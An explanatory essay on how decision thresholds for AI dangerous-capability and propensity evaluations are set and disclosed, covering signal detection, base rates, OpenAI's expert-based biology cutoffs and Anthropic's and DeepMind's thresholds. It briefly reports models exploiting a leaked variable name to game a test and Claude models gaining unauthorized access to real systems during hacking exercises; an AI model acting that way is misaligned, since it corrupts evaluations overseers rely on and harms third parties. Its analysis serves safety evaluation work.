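# Who Should Set and Disclose Decision Thresholds for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

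## What is a decision threshold, and what does moving it change?

A decision threshold, or cutoff, is the value at which a test result changes what someone concludes or does. A doctor uses one when prescribing a drug once a patient's blood pressure passes a certain reading. A fingerprint examiner uses one when judging whether two prints are similar enough to report that they came from the same finger. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have used them too. They test a new model for abilities that could help cause severe harm, and they add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it if the score reaches a cutoff that someone has to choose.

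Many of these tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the maker of ChatGPT uses for these decisions, sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's tests for biological weapons cover five stages of the work, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. To find out what a determined attacker could extract, the company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since better methods of drawing out a model's abilities may emerge later.

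A propensity evaluation measures how often a model tends to behave harmfully, regardless of what it is able to do. To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent and counted the flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, conduct that goes against what developers or users intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the top level of cyberattack capability in the company's framework. A model can evidently become better behaved while becoming more capable of harm, so a cutoff for one kind of test is no guide to a cutoff for the other.

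A safety framework is a developer's published policy for acting on test results, which links levels of capability to safeguards and decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. These policies change often. Anthropic substantially rewrote its own in February 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the notes on the old safety levels in an appendix and has a chapter on Risk Reports. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the definitions in version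 2, dated April 2025, are liable to change.

### Risk, capability and score

The word "threshold" covers three different things in this field, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Older industries use numerical thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals use it to cause a given amount of damage. Estimates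 of such probabilities are still highly unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to let risk thresholds inform their decisions without determining them.

A capability threshold describes in words an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known threat. Before Astra's release, OpenAI restated the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies when given only a general goal. Neither definition contains a test score. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry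 body, describes capability thresholds as the most common kind in safety frameworks. They are easier to measure than risk, and closer to actual harm than the amount of computing power used in training, which is at best a first filter.

An indicative threshold is a score on one test that a developer treats as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI sets these scores in advance for its automated tests. A score above the indicative threshold does not by itself establish that the model has reached the capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results together with other evidence, and its conclusion also rests on what OpenAI's framework calls "holistic judgment".

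Ideally, each layer would follow from the one above. Koessler and colleagues describe a process of deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping the routes by which a model could lead to harm, and finding the level of capability at which the risk would become too great. A developer would then look for test scores that indicate that level. In practice, the layers are only loosely connected. Koessler and colleagues found that companies focused mostly on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less on how likely that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that capability thresholds stand in for risk but often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape.

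The link from capabilities to scores is no firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 25% for how far it stated its thresholds in numbers. The threshold for automated AI research was fairly precise, but the policy did not say how Anthropic would measure it, and the other thresholds had no numbers. Terminology is also inconsistent. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its thresholds "risk thresholds" although it defined them by what a model could do.

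### One test, several cutoffs

The effect of moving a cutoff is easiest to see at the lowest layer, the score on a single test. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate how good a test is from where its cutoff lies. Here the "signal" is a model that really is dangerous. Flagging such a model is a hit, passing it is a miss, and flagging a harmless model is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that it flags. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) notes that researchers have used the same approach for human observers, medical tests and automated systems.

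Suppose harmless models' scores on a test follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous models' scores follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of 2. The curves overlap, so some harmless models outscore some dangerous ones, and no cutoff sorts every model correctly.

| Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
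|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | about 3 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | about 10 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if the alternative is. For a flag, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, applies the same calculation to a fingerprint examiner's report of an identification. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence for either hypothesis.

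The top and bottom rows describe the same test, though someone who saw only that column might conclude that the test in the bottom row was three times as good. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity, the distance between the two curves, as d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve. Sensitivity is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 at a cutoff of 0.5, 1 − (−1) = 2 at a cutoff of 1, and 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 at a cutoff of 1.5. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], rises from −0.5 through 0 to 0.5 as the tester becomes more reluctant to flag.

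A better test would move the two curves further apart. If their means were three standard deviations apart, a cutoff of 1.5 would catch 93% of dangerous models and flag only 7% of harmless ones. That single cutoff would match the best figure in each of the two columns.

Thompson shows that lowering a cutoff that falls between two overlapping normal curves makes a positive result weaker evidence, whatever the particular numbers. Lowering the cutoff also makes a pass stronger evidence that a model is harmless. At a cutoff of 1.5, a pass is about 3 times as probable from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, but at 0.5 it is about 10 times as probable. Readers therefore need to know the cutoff to judge how strong the evidence from a flag or a pass is.

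Real evaluations are less tidy than this, and the right-hand curve is the biggest problem. To estimate a hit rate, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests flag them. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how much evidence a flag or a pass provides.

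### What a flag and a pass are worth

The probability that a flagged model is dangerous depends on both the likelihood ratio and the base rate, which is how probable danger was before anyone saw the result. A likelihood ratio of 5.3 therefore does not make a flagged model 5.3 times as likely to be dangerous as harmless. If 10% of the models coming to this test are dangerous, a tester who uses a cutoff of 1 on 1,000 models flags 84 of the 100 dangerous ones and 143 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 227 flagged models, 84 are dangerous, or 37%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Prior odds of 1 to 9 times 5.3 gives odds of 0.59, or a probability of 37%. With a base rate of 1%, the same flag would mean a probability of about 5%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap.

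Keeping the base rate at 10% and adding a stricter cutoff, in the sense of one that takes a higher score to set off, gives these figures:

| Cutoff | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 71% | 5.4% |

In its framework, OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". The middle column shows precision. Recall is another name for the hit rate, which falls from 93% at the first cutoff to 50% at the last. Moving the cutoff can raise one only by lowering the other. If a tester kept raising the cutoff, almost every flag would eventually be correct, but there would be hardly any flags, so *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* treats that limit as mainly of theoretical interest.

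### The price of each mistake

Nothing in either table identifies the best cutoff. For that one has to know how bad each mistake is. A false alarm means a needless delay, or safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users. A miss could mean deaths. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, then acting on the danger has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and not acting has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when

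p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/21, or 4.8%. Anyone who accepts that ratio should strengthen the safeguards even on a model that is 95% likely to be harmless. Kaur derives the equivalent rule for AI safety tests. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces the rule to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970, and calls the resulting threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant".

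With a cutoff of 2, a model that passes still has a 5.4% chance of being dangerous. This is above 4.8%, the level above which the developer's own estimates justify adding safeguards. The developer should therefore add them whether a model passes or is flagged, so the test result doesn't change what the developer should do. A pass at this cutoff is unsafe to rely on, even though the cutoff looks rigorous because a flag is strong evidence of danger.

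If a false alarm counts as one unit and a miss as 20, the mistakes on 1,000 models add up to about 1,020 units at a cutoff of 2. Flagging every model without testing any would add up to 900. The total is lowest, at about 408 units, with a cutoff near 0.6. When misses count for much more than false alarms, a careful developer therefore has reason to choose a lower cutoff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar policy, in which the company has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it.

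The cutoff of 0.6 depends on how bad each mistake is assumed to be as much as on the test. People who agree on every score the test has produced could still choose different cutoffs. Someone who thought a miss and a false alarm equally bad would choose about 2.1. Someone who thought a miss 100 times as bad would choose about −0.2, and would flag more than half of all harmless models. If a miss is 20 times as bad, as before, but the base rate is 1%, the best cutoff is about 1.8.

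The same judgements determine how much testing is enough. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe and treats an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a delay. To distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, this regulator would need 915 test prompts with no harmful answer. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the number rises to 92,097.

Neither input has a settled value. According to Koessler and colleagues, setting an acceptable level of risk involves deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. The base rate is not much easier to estimate, because there is no large population of comparable models already sorted into dangerous and harmless.

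A developer can write a cutoff into a test protocol without mentioning base rates or how bad each kind of error is, but the cutoff still implies some combination of the two. In the worked example, with a base rate of 10%, a cutoff of 1.5 minimizes expected harm only if a miss is about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. With a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be about 36 times as bad. Nobody can tell from the test scores which combination is right, or whose view of it should count.

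## Where do the cutoffs in dangerous-capability tests come from?

In principle, a developer could calculate a cutoff from the base rate and how serious each kind of mistake would be, but OpenAI uses simpler methods for its published cutoffs on biology tests. For tests that bear on its High level, it sets the cutoff near a good human expert's score on the same questions. For tests that bear on its Critical level, it relies mostly on internal discussion and expert opinion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds mainly in words and judge the evidence once they have it.

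### Cutoffs based on experts' scores

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports four tests for signs that the model can give novices the kind of help that defines the High level in biology. All four cover practical laboratory knowledge, especially troubleshooting failed procedures. In the scores below, refused questions receive no credit.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Cutoff | Astra's score |
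|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.78% |
| ProtocolQA (open-ended) | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.36% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | not stated | 80% | 63.33% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.44% |

Three of the cutoffs are set at the 80th percentile of a group of experts, the score that four out of five of them did not beat. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied the virology questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker earns credit only by picking every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. A score of 30.8% reached the 78th percentile, and OpenAI rounds this to 31% as its estimate of the 80th.

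For ProtocolQA, OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions from the research group FutureHouse into short-answer questions, which are harder. Each presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error, along with the failed result, and the test-taker has to say how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 54%. TroubleshootingBench covers procedures that are not available online. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, with three questions on each, and the 80th-percentile score among twelve independent experts was 36.4%.

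OpenAI set the 80% cutoff for tacit knowledge by taking the experts' most common answer to each question and counting how often that answer was right. The 80% is a share of questions, not a percentile. A group's most common answer tends to be right more often than its members' own answers. If five experts each had a 70% chance of getting a true-or-false question right, and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 84% of the time. This cutoff may therefore be more demanding than one based on a single strong expert.

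The cutoffs differ mostly because some tests are harder or more strictly marked than others. The 31% cutoff on the virology test is not evidence that OpenAI is more worried about virology than about the procedures in ProtocolQA.

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above their cutoffs. Only two of the scores in the table exceed them, but the tacit-knowledge score rises to 90% if refused questions count as correct. The company also suspects that two of the three tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, are saturated or nearly saturated, and is considering retiring both. A test is saturated when capable models all do about as well as anyone can, so their scores no longer distinguish them. TroubleshootingBench is a surprising candidate, since Astra scored only 63.46% even with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI may have in mind that scores can level off well below 100% if some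 questions are ambiguous or have faulty answers.

If every new model exceeds a test's cutoff, whether or not the model is dangerous, then exceeding it is hardly evidence of danger. Without the two doubtful tests, one result is above its cutoff and one is below. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change that conclusion. The decision was based more on caution, and less on the four cutoffs, than the count of three results out of four above their cutoffs suggests.

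### How exact are these numbers?

Astra's one result below the line, on ProtocolQA, is less clear-cut than it looks. With refused questions counted as correct, it scored 45.37%, or 49 out of 108. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate on the whole pool is

0.454 ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108) = 0.454 ± 0.094,

or roughly 36% to 55%. The cutoff of 54% lies inside it.

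The result still suggests that Astra's true success rate is below 54%, since a model with a true rate of exactly 54% would score this low only about 4% of the time. The interval may also overstate the uncertainty in the comparison with the experts. If they answered the same 108 questions, an unusually hard set would have lowered their scores too.

The cutoff is also an estimate. TroubleshootingBench, which has the smallest group of experts, sets its cutoff at the 80th percentile of twelve scores. By the usual method of interpolation, that is four-fifths of the way from the fourth-best score to the third-best, so the cutoff depends largely on one expert's score. A different twelve experts might have produced a different cutoff.

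We can calculate how far off the cutoff might be without knowing the shape of the distribution. Each randomly chosen expert has an 80% chance of scoring below the true 80th percentile, so the number who do so out of twelve follows a binomial distribution. The range from the seventh-lowest score to the highest contains the true value whenever between 7 and 11 of the experts fall below it, which happens about 91% of the time. That range covers half the group. The top score is not a safe upper limit either, because there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all twelve experts fall below the true 80th percentile. Larger groups give better estimates. With 19 experts, the range from the eighth-best score to the best contains the true value about 96% of the time, and with 36, the range from the thirteenth-best to the third-best contains it about 97% of the time.

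Another weakness of TroubleshootingBench is that its 156 questions come from only 52 protocols. If the questions were independent, the interval around Astra's 48.44% would run from about 41% to 56%, entirely above the 36.4% cutoff. But a model that understands a protocol will probably do well on all three of its questions. In the extreme case, where a model always gets all three right or all three wrong, the test effectively has 52 questions, and the interval widens to about 35% to 62%, which includes the cutoff. The correct width is presumably somewhere between these two.

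These caveats don't apply to the virology result, since 55.78% is far above the cutoff on any reasonable calculation. Nor would the uncertainties have changed how OpenAI classified Astra, because if the true ProtocolQA result were above the cutoff, the company would only have had another reason to choose High. The margins of error would matter much more for a model that came close to the cutoff on several tests.

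### Why should matching an expert count as dangerous?

OpenAI starts from the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. A novice may not know why an experiment failed, and would normally need an experienced colleague to explain it. A model that can diagnose such failures as well as a strong expert might take that colleague's place.

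This is a sensible reason to test troubleshooting, but a weaker reason to put the cutoff at expert level. The capability threshold concerns what a novice can do with the model's help, while the test scores the model on its own. A model that scores well below the cutoff could still be dangerous, since a mediocre adviser who is available at any hour may be much better than none. OpenAI's definition of High also compares the model with the tools of 2021, not with a good virologist.

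The danger could also begin well above the cutoff. SecureBio's virologists got nearly four-fifths of the virology questions wrong, though they are presumably able to do virology. A high score on a test that most practitioners do badly on doesn't establish that a model could talk a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which sets out where the industry agrees, adds that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker would also need a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum therefore recommends using its biosafety threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards.

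OpenAI does not explain in its system card why it chose the 80th percentile rather than the median or the 95th. On the virology test, Astra falls on the same side of all three cutoffs. On ProtocolQA, however, Astra could well have scored above a cutoff set at the experts' median.

Still, expert scores have advantages as a basis for cutoffs. They account for the difficulty of each test, outsiders can repeat the measurement, and they don't require a guess about how many people want to build a weapon. The obvious alternative is an uplift study, in which novices attempt a task with or without the model's help. OpenAI counts laboratory uplift studies among its "deep dives", which it uses to check the results of its automated tests. These studies take a lot of resources, but a developer that ran enough of them could find the test score at which the model's help begins to make novices succeed more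 often, and put the cutoff there.

### Cutoffs based on experts' opinions

A model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI thinks creative ideas and the design of new pathogens are among the bottlenecks here. It tests design ability with four prediction tasks, none of which involves designing a pathogen. The last column gives the better result from Astra and a helpful-only version, which does not refuse dangerous requests.

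| Task | What the model predicts | Measure | Cutoff | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid | Which variants of a viral shell will package well | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 | How single mutations affect a human protein | R², share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 | How well bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammals' receptors | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
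| Phage–plasmid | Which mutations will appear next in a virus of bacteria and its host's plasmids | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI's AAV cutoff is a preliminary figure based on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. For comparison, a simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. The other three cutoffs come from rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI says each was difficult to set. For the phage task, OpenAI also had a statistical baseline that predicts new mutations from the genes and positions that mutated repeatedly in other runs of the experiment.

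Negative log-likelihood penalizes a model for giving a low probability to mutations that then occur. By this measure, Astra is far from the cutoff. If the figures are averages per mutation and use natural logarithms, Astra would have to give the mutations that occurred about 24 times as much probability to get from 12.58 to 9.40.

These cutoffs have a weaker basis than those for High. Virologists' scores on a virology test are at least measurements, but nobody has measured how the ability to rank viral shells relates to the ability to design a pathogen, so the experts were making informed guesses. Chance also affects which experts take part. If the 14 answers to a question had a standard deviation of 0.15, their average would be uncertain by about 0.08 either way. That is more than the gap between Astra's score and the AAV cutoff, although the AAV cutoff did not come from that survey.

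An argument about difficulty still supports the conclusion. OpenAI points out that the SHP2 task is more constrained than open-ended design, since the model is given measurements for about half of the mutations and only has to predict the rest. A model that does poorly on this easier problem is unlikely to do well on the harder one. A score above 0.60 would be much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score is that it isn't. For now OpenAI only needs to draw conclusions from low scores, because Astra was below all four cutoffs. Astra came closest to the cutoff on AAV, where the 1,100 test sequences leave a sampling error of only about 0.045 either way, so an unlucky sample probably doesn't explain its score. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same, at 0.529.

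### Tests that wear out

Three of the four Critical tests are new. They replace two tests that OpenAI reported for the last time. The cutoffs for both old tests were based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists.

In one of them, the model was given five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. The cutoff was 30%, and Astra scored zero. Exactly one candidate was always correct. The test was not supposed to reveal this, but some intermediate versions of the model inferred it from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". With that information, a model could score 20%, two-thirds of the cutoff, by picking a candidate at random.

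In the other retired test, models designed DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly. The cutoff was a 90% success rate against Ledidi, a freely available design program. OpenAI set the cutoff that high because Ledidi is fairly simple, so beating it some of the time would mean little. Astra won 11.27% of 550 contests. The problem was that another AI model judged which design was better, and nobody checked its verdicts in a laboratory. OpenAI expects that as models improve, it will become harder to tell whether they win through real skill or by copying the judge's mistakes.

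Outside biology, tests have stopped being useful mainly because models became too good at them. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity, Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench, because they are saturated. Astra has already got a perfect score on one of the replacements, ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning effort. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI has since built a version from flaws made public after Astra's training cutoff. In AI research, OpenAI replaced one test that was close to saturation and another that contained unsolvable problems.

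Every replacement test needs a new cutoff, often without past scores to help set it. One alternative to a cutoff is to compare models, as in SecureBio's evaluation of Astra. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of published performance when asked to reproduce biological AI models from scientific papers, compared with 69% for Sol. The system card gives no cutoff for this or SecureBio's other tests, and mostly compares Astra with earlier models. Such comparisons show whether risk is rising, but not when it has become too high.

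### Thresholds in words

Developers broadly agree on what the test scores are meant to detect. The Frontier Model Forum found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all contained some version of the same biosafety threshold. A model crosses this threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

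The frameworks agree less than they appear to. They variously set the cutoff at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement about what these words mean. They also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Amazon, for example, compares it with whatever else is publicly available. With a moving baseline, each new model might add only a little to what people already have, even as the total help available becomes dangerous. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but may become less relevant as the world changes. The same label can also mean different things. As of May 2025, Microsoft's Critical level included a model that significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, while OpenAI reserves Critical for new threats or full automation.

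Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The upper one concerns new weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the policy's footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, "a small number" might be hundreds, and "otherwise" means in a world with only the AI models of 2023. These definitions are much more precise than "significantly", but they don't include a test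 score.

Anthropic says it cannot give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024, it explained that such tests might miss new risks or be overly cautious and flag models well short of the real threshold. It also said the most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. Anthropic now expects a developer to make a strong argument for safety from the best evidence available at the time.

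OpenAI's experience gives this some support. A list of deciding tests drawn up before Astra would have included two that OpenAI has now dropped and two that it may drop soon. But a developer that has not said beforehand what would change its mind can look at the results first and then decide what they mean. Setting a cutoff in advance, even a bad one, makes that harder to do unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments.

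Anthropic's recent judgments about its upper threshold, CB-2, illustrate the difficulty. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR noted how much the decision depended on labour-intensive evaluations. The latest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could find dated from May.

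The November system card for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives new figures but apparently no new cutoff. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from a study in which teams of experts worked on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have changed that conclusion. For example, the card apparently doesn't say whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough.

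Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. A model that reaches one has its safety case reviewed before release. Under the level for harmful manipulation, described in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a model qualifies if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The level for cyberattacks has a similar structure and requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

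These definitions mix capability with risk. Expected harm depends on how many attackers there are and how good the defences are, so testing the model alone can't show whether it has reached the level. Jackson and colleagues find that many companies' cyber thresholds are only weakly connected to empirical evidence. Some are at least specific. For example, one condition set by Magic, a developer of coding models, is that its model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

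In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner. These act as a second, lower threshold. Crossing it can lead to closer attention and modest precautions instead of a full set of safeguards, so a developer with two thresholds does not have to choose between many false alarms and many misses. Anthropic's policy suggests that something similar might be sensible for automated AI research, but Anthropic has not adopted it.

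### A threshold with a number in it

Automated research is also where Anthropic's policy comes closest to a numerical cutoff. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automation.

Anthropic counts progress as such an acceleration only if it observes or expects twice the normal rate. It compares the rate with both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency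 of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9, doubling the rate would raise that factor to about 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress. If AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed down, the threshold would not be met, however much the tools contributed.

OpenAI instead rates a model High if its effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but still fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level.

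The definition now includes a number, but it is still not easy to apply. The commentary *Reading It For The Cybers*, on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so it has to look at the pace of progress itself. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks doing this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. The best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extends far to both sides of it.

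The choice of baseline also matters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR measured the acceleration against March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research towards the end of that period, the baseline is too high and the true acceleration is greater than measured. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

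## How can a cutoff be set for what a model tends to do?

OpenAI had to see Astra break into a well-defended browser only once to establish that it could. A propensity evaluation measures how often a model misbehaves, which a single run can't establish, so its cutoff has to be a maximum number of failures in a given number of tasks.

That number should depend on how much people use the model. If they give it N tasks a year and the developer will tolerate at most F serious failures a year, the cutoff is F/N. With 100 million tasks and a tolerance of 100 failures, the cutoff is one in a million. As with any cutoff, the tolerance depends on how bad a failure is, but a low failure rate can still produce many failures at this scale. An employee who handles ten tasks a day and does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks would go about four years between incidents, while a model with the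 same failure rate and 100 million tasks a year would cause 10,000 incidents a year.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million tasks. The true rate could well be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

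A cutoff of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. The test would also be hard to pass, since a model with half the permitted failure rate would complete 3 million trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true failure rate of about one in 28 million.

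A developer might be able to test a model on 3 million short questions, but many of the worrying failures happen in long tasks. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises, and each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 3 million runs would take more than 3,000 years of running time, although a developer could do many in parallel.

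Repeating the same few tests doesn't solve the problem. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 30,000 times each without a failure, it has its 3 million clean trials but has sampled only 100 situations. Even if it chose them at random, the rule of three allows for up to 3% of situations in which the model would fail every time.

### Better than the last model

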